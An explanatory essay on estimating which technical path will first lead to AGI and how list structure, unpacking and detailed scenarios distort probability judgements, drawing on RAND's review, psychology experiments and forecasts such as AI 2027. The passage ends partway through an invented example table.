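# Estimating which development path will lead to advanced AI, and how preference distorts the estimate

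## Development paths, timelines and scenarios

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Companies and governments now plan for the possibility of AGI, and forecasters publish probabilities for how and when it will come. These probabilities are hard to judge because there are no past AGIs to compare them with. They are also hard to take at face value, because many of the people who know most about a design are building it, have invested in it or fear it. People who want AGI to come soon, or from a particular kind of machine, may rate that outcome as more probable than the evidence warrants, but those who build the machine may also know things about it that outsiders do not.

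Public discussion of AGI tends to confuse development paths, timelines and scenarios. A development path is a technical route to AGI, such as enlarging today's neural networks or copying a brain into a computer. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and the most useful kind gives a probability for each year. A scenario describes a course of events, usually by adding dates, actors and consequences to one path.

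*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a scenario. It describes rapid progress from that year's systems to AI that automates AI research. If those events do not happen on schedule, the scenario is wrong, but larger neural networks might still reach AGI in 2034. A forecaster can also estimate a timeline without having a path in mind, by extending a trend, or favour a path and have no idea of the date.

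### Probability as a degree of belief

A weather forecaster can check a "70% chance of rain" against hundreds of similar days. AGI will first arrive only once, so there are no similar cases to count. A probability for it expresses how confident a person is, given what they know. Someone who gives an outcome a 20% probability should be as willing to bet on it as on drawing a red ball from a bag of 20 red balls and 80 white ones.

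Two people with different evidence can give different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake, but each person's probabilities must be consistent with one another. If a list of outcomes covers every possibility and no two can both happen, their probabilities add up to 100%. A list of paths therefore needs an entry for "some other path, perhaps unknown" (the leftover category) and another for the chance that AGI never arrives.

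A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Take 100 equally likely futures, with invented numbers. AGI arrives by 2040 in 60 of them, and in 42 of those 60 it comes from scaled-up neural networks. Given arrival by 2040, the probability of that path is 42/60, or 70%. Now suppose that scaled-up networks get there first in 50 of the 100 futures, late arrivals included. Given that path, the probability of arrival by 2040 is 42/50, or 84%. The probability that both hold is 42%. The general rule is

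P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

All three figures describe the same beliefs, but a newspaper that reported "a 70% chance that scaling brings AGI by 2040" would be using the wrong one.

### What counts as AGI

Forecasters also define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, which the RAND researchers checked and revised.) OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter definition requires systems to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score systems against a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. On their scale, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5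 57%, with long-term memory a serious gap. Other definitions require a system to pursue goals of its own, automate nearly all AI research, do original science, or change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The remaining definition, "high-level machine intelligence", is common in expert surveys. Sarma and colleagues describe it in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a considerably lower standard.

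They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when common products use it, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps can be long. After American factories began to adopt electricity, manufacturing productivity took two to four decades to rise. Software can spread much faster, but a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

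### Scaling present neural networks

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, which training changes gradually until the outputs fit the data. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text. The scaling path keeps this method and adds computing power, data and money, along with modest improvements to the algorithms.

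Its main support comes from the scaling laws. When developers multiply computing power or data by a given factor, the network's prediction error falls by a roughly predictable fraction, and this pattern has held over several orders of magnitude. But nobody has shown how far reducing this error moves a system towards general intelligence. Data may also run short. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the stock of good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and whether model-generated text can replace it is an open question.

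Large trained networks lead the field because they already do a wide range of cognitive work, and no other path yet does. In results published in January 2026 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, OpenAI's older o1 model scored about 8%, its GPT-5.2 scored 35%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37%. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and described it as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". This is a company's account of its own product, but it suggests where developers see progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and later models have gone well past that.

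Investment supports the same conclusion. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Sarma and colleagues treat this spending as an implicit but flawed forecast, because the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest claims, and a company may spend because it fears a competitor, without believing that AGI is close.

### Neural networks plus new ideas

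Another group of researchers expects neural networks to be part of the answer but thinks developers still lack an essential idea. This path requires finding that idea and then showing that it works at scale. The best-known proposal comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the inventors of the convolutional networks used in computer vision, who left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, July 2026) reports why he left and why he considers large language models a dead end.

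A world model is a system's internal representation of how its surroundings behave, which it can use to predict the results of its actions. LeCun's design for learning one is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). While a language model predicts the next word, a JEPA system turns what it observes into an abstract representation and makes its predictions there, so it need not reproduce every detail of the scene. LeCun said at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

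LeCun gave more of his reasons in Seoul on 12 October, in remarks reported by The Korea Herald and relayed by 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026). He said a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself under all conditions, or a robot that does a task without being trained for it. He concluded that language is easy for machines and the physical world is hard. He granted that language models do well at programming and mathematics, which he attributed to the predictable sequences in those fields.

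The driving comparison is good evidence that present systems learn physical skills inefficiently. It is weaker evidence about AGI as defined above, because much cognitive work happens on a screen. Sarma and colleagues propose testing more directly whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems that require causal reasoning and many steps. If the models remain brittle on such problems, the case that an idea is missing gets stronger.

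LeCun disagrees with the scaling camp about the path to advanced AI, but this does not commit him to a distant date. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and that it could take much longer. His quarrel with the scaling camp also goes beyond technical questions. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "deluded". Both men run companies that depend on the paths they favour.

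### Hybrids, borrowed algorithms and evolution

Neural-symbolic hybrids combine neural networks with symbolic AI, an older approach in which programmers write down explicit rules, facts and logical steps. Developers hope to get flexibility from the network and reliability from the rules. This requires a dependable way to turn the network's output into symbols that the rules can handle, and back again. Symbolic AI boomed in the 1980s. Its most ambitious project, the Cyc knowledge base, received about $500 million over a decade, a small sum compared with present spending on networks.

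Loose hybrids are already common in 2026, since a language model that writes and runs a program uses symbolic software for part of the task. Sarma and colleagues describe such tool use as part of the scaling position. Two forecasters could watch the same system reach AGI and credit different paths, unless they had agreed beforehand on the boundary between them.

Other researchers want to take algorithms or layouts from neuroscience without copying any particular brain. They would need to know which features of the brain produce intelligence and which are incidental. Work of this kind is still at the scale of insects. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), for instance, uses the fly's wiring diagram as the layout of an artificial network that controls a simulated body.

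Evolutionary search would generate many candidate programs, keep the better ones, vary them and repeat. Natural selection produced human intelligence this way, so the method can work in principle. Reproducing it would take an enormous amount of computing and an environment in which more intelligent programs do better. Engineers could save time by selecting for intelligence directly, which nature seldom did. But nobody knows how much luck was involved in the evolution of human intelligence, and a repeat might take many more attempts. No known project is close to the necessary scale.

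### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain, copied from scans. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation need only give the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one.

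Brain emulation requires recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a computer model with a real or simulated body. Mapping has advanced most visibly. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of adult fruit flies, and the cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Recording is less advanced, and no method yet captures single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

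*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., preprint, October 2026) suggests how much behaviour a wiring diagram alone can produce. The researchers turned the connectome of one female fly into a network of 172,433 model neurons. They kept the settings of an earlier published model, trained nothing, and placed the network in a simulated body, with two fixed rules linking senses to neurons and neurons to legs. The simulated flies walked through arenas with obstacles and reached 95% of 32 odour sources. They reached 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number and type of links, and 2% when the researchers replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off.

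The real wiring matters a great deal, but the connectome leaves things out. Of 15 nerve pathways with a known role, only seven met the criteria the researchers wrote down beforehand. The escape signal did not reach the motor neuron for the jump until they added an electrical connection by hand, because the connectome records only chemical ones. In the fly's centre for learning about smells, an odour activated 68% of the main cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, and the researchers had to weaken one class of connection to lower this.

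A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as this model. Asimov Press' essay *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that a full map of the mouse brain could be finished in about five years for $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that the map would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost at least $7 billion. The essay predicts a human emulation within the next few decades, and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the essay's writer and an Allen Institute scientist both helped write the emulation report.

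The main obstacle is that researchers cannot measure a living human brain completely enough to know what to put into the model, and faster computers would not change that, according to a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and described in The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. The newest large project, which Stanford University announced on 2 November 2026, works within this limit. Stanford plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The article also reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or scientifically useful. Functional MRI, one of the project's two imaging methods, cannot resolve individual neurons, so even a model that worked perfectly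 would be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition.

### RAND's three groups of opinion

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups, and warn that people often fall between them. One group, the scaling maximalists, expects AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s from larger versions of current designs, with AI helping in the research. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Amodei, who predicted at Davos in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

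Paradigm-shift advocates think deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is a sound foundation but insufficient. Those who expect a few targeted innovations to be enough put AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, while those who expect a more radical departure put it in the 2050s or later. LeCun is in the paradigm-shift camp, as is Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, at its more skeptical end. Neither the maximalists' view nor the paradigm-shift view involves much brain emulation or evolutionary search, so a forecaster who divided all their probability between the two would leave none for those paths or for the leftover category.

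Economic skeptics may expect AGI as early as Amodei does, and by the same path, but they doubt that it will quickly transform the economy. Factories, robots and regulations take time to change, companies have to reorganise their work, and workers or voters may resist. They expect most of the large effects in the 2040s or later, whichever path leads to AGI.

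## How the description of a path changes its judged probability

As written, most lists of paths to AGI have overlapping entries, leave out some paths, or both. Psychologists have also found that people assign different probabilities depending on how a question divides and describes the possibilities, even when the description adds no new evidence.

### Drawing lines between paths

Suppose the first AGI is a large neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whichever of the network's attempts earn a reward. When a task requires a proof, the network calls a theorem prover, a symbolic program that applies fixed rules of logic. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof already pairs a network with a symbolic proof checker in roughly this way.

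Sarma and colleagues would probably count such a system as scaling, since they treat tool use as part of the scaling position. Someone who remembers that early language models learned only by predicting text might call reinforcement learning the decisive new idea. An advocate of symbolic AI could call the system a hybrid, because the network needs the prover to guarantee that its proofs are correct.

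These disagreements affect the arithmetic. Say a forecaster gives scaling 50% and hybrids 25%, and has this kind of system in mind for 15 percentage points of each. The two figures seem to cover 75% of the possibilities, but they count some of the same futures twice. The general rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

so the two labels together cover 50 + 25 − 15, or 60%. The reverse mistake is also possible. A forecaster may leave the system out of "scaling" because it uses a prover, and out of "hybrids" because it is mostly a network, and then no entry covers it.

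One remedy is to write down a test for each path and apply the tests in a fixed order. If the winning system copies a particular brain, it counts as emulation. If not, it counts as a hybrid if it would fall short of AGI without its hand-written symbolic parts. A system that passes neither test counts as new ideas if it depends on a method that was unpublished at the time of the forecast. Any other large trained network counts as scaling, and everything else goes into the leftover category. By these tests, the network with the prover is a hybrid only if it would fall short of AGI without the prover. Otherwise it counts as scaling, since reinforcement learning is already a published method.

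Another forecaster could reasonably apply the tests in a different order and get different totals. So if one person gives "scaling" 40% and another gives it 70%, they may expect the same developments and disagree only about which ones count as scaling.

### What people miss in an incomplete list

In the best-known experiment on incomplete lists, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, *Fault Trees*) studied how people use a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also gives the design and the main results.

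One group of 93 people saw a tree with six kinds of fault and a seventh branch, "All Other Problems". Another group of 29 saw the same tree without three of the six. The researchers warned both groups that the named branches probably did not cover everything. The participants then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

| Cause of the failure | Full tree | Shortened tree |
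|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

The shortened tree left out faulty starters and ignitions, so these belonged under "other". The share for "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%, and the participants spread most of the missing share over the three causes they could see. A third group of 26 people saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They gave "other" 22.7%, but consistency with the full tree required 61.1%.

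The researchers repeated the study with car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave "other" 6.0%. Those who saw the shortened one gave it 21.5%, when they should have given it 44.1%. They moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for lay people who saw the same shortened tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but by these figures the mechanics did somewhat better. There were only 29 mechanics in all, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found in its first experiment that people who knew the subject better were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

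The experiment tested whether the two groups' estimates agreed. Nobody checked the estimates against records of real breakdowns, so the full-tree group may also have made errors. But both groups were judging the same cars, so at least one group's estimates must be wrong.

In a second study, omitting branches from the tree also lowered people's estimates of how likely a starting failure of any kind was. If AGI forecasters behave the same way, a questionnaire that names only scaling will inflate scaling's share, and may also lower the probability they give to AGI arriving by 2050.

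Psychologists disagree about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), file a missing cause under a listed one (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Ambiguity matters for AI because someone who sees no entry for hybrids may put the network with the prover under "scaling", which would be a choice of label rather than a mistake like forgetting that brain emulation exists.

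### Support theory and partition dependence

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A as against B is A's share of the total:

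P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Replacing a general description with a list of its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually increases support. The list brings to mind possibilities that the general description did not, and makes each one more vivid.

In an invented example, a forecaster compares "scaling" with "any other path", and the support for them is 6 and 3, so scaling gets a probability of 6/9, or 67%. Someone then rewrites "any other path" as "new ideas, hybrids, brain emulation or something nobody has named". These four have support of 2, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 5. Scaling falls to 6/11, or 55%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. A rival could push the number back up by unpacking "scaling" into larger models, longer training and more computing at the time of use.

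A forecaster who judges five paths one at a time, each against everything else, will therefore tend to give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. When there are only two possibilities, Tversky and Koehler expected the two answers to add up to exactly 100%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues later found, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, that some pairs of answers added up to more than 100% and others to less. So the formula is a good guide to the direction of the unpacking effect but a poor way to calculate an exact correction. Tversky and Koehler also found that the excess was smaller when people judged frequencies, which is a reason to ask forecasters in how many of 100 imagined futures each path leads to advanced AI.

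Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, identified partition dependence, a related effect that depends on the number of entries in a list. They suggest that people start by giving every entry the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The answers stay too close to an equal split, whatever the entries are.

A hypothetical forecaster would give scaling 60% on reflection, but their answer gives 70% weight to that figure and 30% to an equal split across the listed options. (The weights are invented.) If the list has two options, "scaling" and "anything else", the answer is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50, or 57%. If the list has six options, the equal split gives each about 17%, and the answer falls to 47%. The longer list lowers the forecast by ten points without adding any evidence about AI.

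Fox and Clemen found the same bias for continuous quantities, which include dates. A survey might offer the ranges "before 2030", "2030 to 2034", "2035 to 2039" and "2040 or later". A respondent who splits probability equally among these puts 75% before 2040. If the ranges are "before 2040", "2040 to 2059", "2060 to 2079" and "2080 or later", an equal split puts 25% before 2040. Respondents who knew nothing about AI could give very different timelines depending on which ranges they saw.

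The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking others for probabilities, also showed it. Fox and Clemen argue that forgetting, ambiguous categories and the wish to please the experimenter cannot fully explain it. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a later replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, also supports partition dependence but finds it "more nuanced and context-dependent than expected". Subtracting a fixed amount from every survey answer would therefore be a mistake. But the bias seems likely to be large for AGI, because nobody has the kind of experience with paths to AGI that a mechanic has with cars.

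### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how machine intelligence would arrive. Hanson described their starting positions in a blog post, *Setting The Stage*. Both thought it feasible to write an intelligent program directly, "based on a few big and lots of little insights", and to emulate real human brains. Hanson expected emulation to come first. Progress in hand-written AI looked slow to him, and most older AI researchers thought success was many decades away. Reasonable trend projections suggested that emulation would take about two to six decades. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky thought direct coding was more likely to come first.

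Hanson called this a modest disagreement. They differed much more on whether one hand-coded program might suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%. He attributed both disagreements to their different methods. Hanson relied on standard ideas from the study of economic growth, and thought Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own that few others had tested.

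The leading AI systems in 2026 fit neither path well. Engineers write the program that trains a language model, but the model's ability to translate a sentence or solve an equation comes from weights set during training, not from rules anyone wrote. A language model is also not a copy of anyone's brain. Yudkowsky could claim large networks for his side because their developers needed a few big insights and many small ones, and Hanson could answer that nobody coded the result by hand. If they had bet on the path in 2008, they might now disagree about who won.

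Hanson wrote that the feasible approaches "include" these two, so he did not present his list as complete. But a reader who turned the debate into a forecast, with say 60% for emulation and 40% for direct coding, would have left no probability for large trained networks. An entry for "some other path" would at least have covered them, and adding it would only have required the reader to admit ignorance.

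It is harder to say how large the leftover category should be today. A single debate cannot supply a base rate, and the fault-tree experiment is an imperfect guide. Its participants overlooked causes that any mechanic could have named, whereas a forecaster cannot list methods that nobody has invented. This suggests that a first guess at the category's share will be too low. But in 2008 no path had produced a system with wide-ranging abilities, and now one has. A method that nobody has named would have to appear, develop and overtake large networks already in use. That is unlikely by 2030 and much easier to imagine by 2060, so a forecaster should give the leftover category a larger share for later dates. Hanson's range of two to six decades for emulation runs from 2028 to 2068, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

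### Adding detail to a scenario

Dividing the possibilities badly can distort a whole list. Describing one possibility in detail can distort the judgement of that possibility by itself. The relevant law is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Among 100 equally likely futures, every one in which both A and B happen is also one in which A happens, so A and B together cannot be more probable than A. Adding a detail to a scenario therefore cannot raise its probability.

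In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed how often people break this rule. They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well a description fits Linda, and "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller".

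Clear wording and training made the error much less common but did not remove it. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 students to rate the probability of each statement on a scale, where this reading makes little sense. Of these, 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. The error rate fell to 57% when the researchers wrote that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist. It was 56% when students chose which statement to bet on, and 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

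Expert knowledge did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman gave physicians a patient's diagnosis and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. In 91% of cases on average, the physicians ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had understood that the patient might have other symptoms.

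The experiments most relevant to scenarios involve details that are causally linked. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers assigned the age to an unrelated Mr. G. instead, so that it could no longer help explain the heart attack, the error rate fell to 29%.

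In July 1982 the researchers tested this idea at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, where 115 participants answered questions about 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and their average answer was 0.14%. Others judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would also completely suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. (Both averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few large answers.) In another question, participants gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when it was combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

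Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so the contradiction is between the group averages, and the conjunction rule does not show which average was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have been swayed by a persuasive story, or those who did not may have estimated too low because they overlooked a real way for relations to collapse. Tversky and Kahneman suggest a mechanism that allows for both possibilities. They propose that people find it easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be given an invasion than how likely both are together, and that their high answer to the first question raises their answer to the second.

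*AI 2027* poses the same problem on a larger scale. Each of its stages makes the next more believable. AI that writes code speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI. A reader who agrees that the later stages would follow from the earlier ones has judged only conditional probabilities, but may come away thinking the whole story is probable. For the story to come true, the early stages must happen on time, and governments and companies must act as described. The scenario has two alternative endings, and at most one can happen.

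Kokotajlo and his co-authors have said that when they published AI 2027, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have a low probability, such as 15% if every other year has less. Because their medians were later than 2027, they gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. The exact story had to be less probable still, because it also required specific details and one of its endings to come true. If an early detail comes true, the whole story becomes more probable, but the remaining details must still come true.

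Scenarios are still useful. Tversky and Kahneman grant that they can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. For example, a reader who gives the story in *AI 2027* a probability of 2% must give AGI by the end of 2027 at least 2%. A reader who had never considered that AI might automate AI research may also be right to raise their probability that AGI will arrive early by some version of that route. The exact story can never be more probable than that broader outcome.

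### Multiplying ten steps

If people overrate long stories, one remedy is to break a forecast into steps and multiply their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as, roughly, AI that people can train quickly and cheaply to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took this to mean systems already working on a large scale and costing less than $25 an hour for each human they could replace. They estimated the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the steps listed before it had succeeded.

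| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry produces enough chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
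| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The contest judges' own probabilities had ranged from about 10% to 45%. Sanders was working at OpenAI when he helped write the estimate, and he and his co-author both wrote that they were investing their careers in AI. A wish for early AGI is therefore a poor explanation of their estimate.

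Running cost matters most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second, and thought it 80% likely that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. They judged the hardware of 2023 to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve by no more than about 100 times within 15 years. When they combined these uncertainties, AGI was cheap enough to run in only 16% of outcomes.

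Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the whole chain if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated" to be small. Even if each of the ten steps had a 90% chance, the chain would have only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). Each step would need a chance of about 93% for the chain to reach 50%.

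Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy." People list many stages, give each a moderate probability, and multiply them to get a tiny number. They may not have imagined clearly enough what the world would be like if the earlier stages had succeeded, and they may have missed ways to reach the goal that skip a stage.

Incomplete conditioning can make an estimate many times too low. Suppose AI progress over the next 20 years is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a path requires ten steps. Each step succeeds 90% of the time in the fast world and 30% of the time in the slow world, so before anyone knows which world this is, each step has a 60% chance. Multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. The correct answer is half of 0.9¹⁰ plus half of 0.3¹⁰, or about 17%, nearly 30 times as much. Each success is evidence of the fast world, so the chance of the next step rises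 from 60% to 75% after one success, to 84% after two, and continues towards 90%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and replied that their probabilities were conditional. They assumed that in a world on track for AGI, companies would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, and chips would be far cheaper. Without that assumption, their figures for these steps would have been much lower. They also pointed out that success early in the chain can make later steps harder. If computers could do most human work, frightened voters might demand regulation, and a country that saw its rivals acquire AGI might go to war. They thought engineered pandemics would also become more likely, and natural ones less likely. They therefore did more than multiply ten independent guesses. Whether they adjusted their figures enough is a matter of judgement, since readers can check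 a conditional probability only by imagining the same world and making their own estimate.

The other complaint, that the chain omits parallel routes, is partly that a large gain in one factor can make up for losses in others. Suppose the cost of AGI depends on five independent factors, each as likely to turn out better than expected as worse. All five turn out better only 1 time in 32, about 3%, but if the factors are symmetrical, the total cost turns out better than expected half the time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided this mistake within the cost step by combining software needs and hardware progress into one distribution. The mistake is harder to rule out between steps. Slow learning, for example, is a serious obstacle if the algorithms arrive in 2040 but a minor one if they arrive in 2028. AI that could do research but not physical work might also help engineers design the robots,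 chips and factories that the later steps require. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI to speed up robotics, but they doubted that AI would rapidly improve the energy efficiency of chips, which is close to known physical limits.

They replied that their steps were generic and did not depend on any particular algorithm or design. They admitted one strong commitment, that AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on semiconductor transistors made in expensive factories, which seems safe for such an early date. The steps on robots and cost are less generic than they look, because both depend on the contest's definition of AGI. A system that did most cognitive work at a desk, at $200 an hour, would count as AGI in this report but fail both steps. Removing those two steps and keeping the other eight probabilities the same raises the product from 0.4% to about 4%.

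Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also invited readers to put in their own numbers, but warned that it would be hard to get above 10%. An optimist who treats the algorithms and fast learning as certain gets only 1.7%. Treating the running-cost requirement as certain to be met as well gives 10%. Raising only the figure for chips and power, from 46% to 90%, gives 0.8%. Most of the pessimism therefore comes from the three technical steps at the top of the table, especially the comparison between computer hardware and the brain. Arguing that AGI could need far less computing than a brain is a more useful objection to the estimate than complaining about long chains in general.

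Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's framing may also have affected their estimate. Support theory implies that unpacking failure into ten obstacles will make success seem less likely, just as *AI 2027* can make success seem more likely by unpacking it into a series of vivid events. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people tend to overrate plans that need many likely steps and underrate failures that can happen in many unlikely ways, so listing obstacles may correct one error while introducing another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that their result was much lower than they would otherwise have guessed. As with the two averages in Istanbul, their intuition and their product differ, so at least one of them was wrong. To find out which, they would have to work out what the intuitive figure implied for each of the ten steps and see which of those numbers they could not accept.

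## Calculating which path arrives first

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps because every step had to succeed. Paths to AGI combine differently because only one has to succeed. A forecaster can calculate each path's first-arrival probability, the probability that it reaches AGI before all the others. This calculation requires each path's chance of success year by year, not just a single percentage.

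### The race formula

Imagine for a moment that each path had no rivals. For path i, the density f_i(t) describes how likely it is to reach AGI about t years from now: over a short interval of length dt, the probability is f_i(t) dt. The survival function S_j(t) is the probability that path j has still not reached AGI after t years. Path i comes first at time t if it succeeds then and every other path is still unfinished. If the paths are independent, meaning that news about one would tell a forecaster nothing about the others, these probabilities multiply. Adding up the results for every possible t gives

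P(i first) = ∫₀^∞ f_i(t) ∏_{j≠i} S_j(t) dt.

The symbol ∏ multiplies the survival probabilities of all paths except i. The integral ∫ adds up the contributions of every moment from now (0) onwards without limit (∞). If every path might fail forever, the first-arrival probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that AGI never arrives.

The formula becomes much simpler if each path has a constant hazard rate λ_i, so that its chance of success in the coming year stays the same for as long as it has not succeeded. Then S_i(t) = e^(−λ_i t) and f_i(t) = λ_i e^(−λ_i t). The expression inside the integral becomes λ_i e^(−Λt), where Λ is the sum of all the rates, and the integral comes to

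P(i first) = λ_i / Λ.

The median wait until the first arrival is ln 2 / Λ, or about 0.69 divided by the total rate. The table shows an invented example with three paths, before and after the forecaster doubles the rate for scaling.

| Path | Yearly rate | Arrives first | Yearly rate, scaling doubled | Arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
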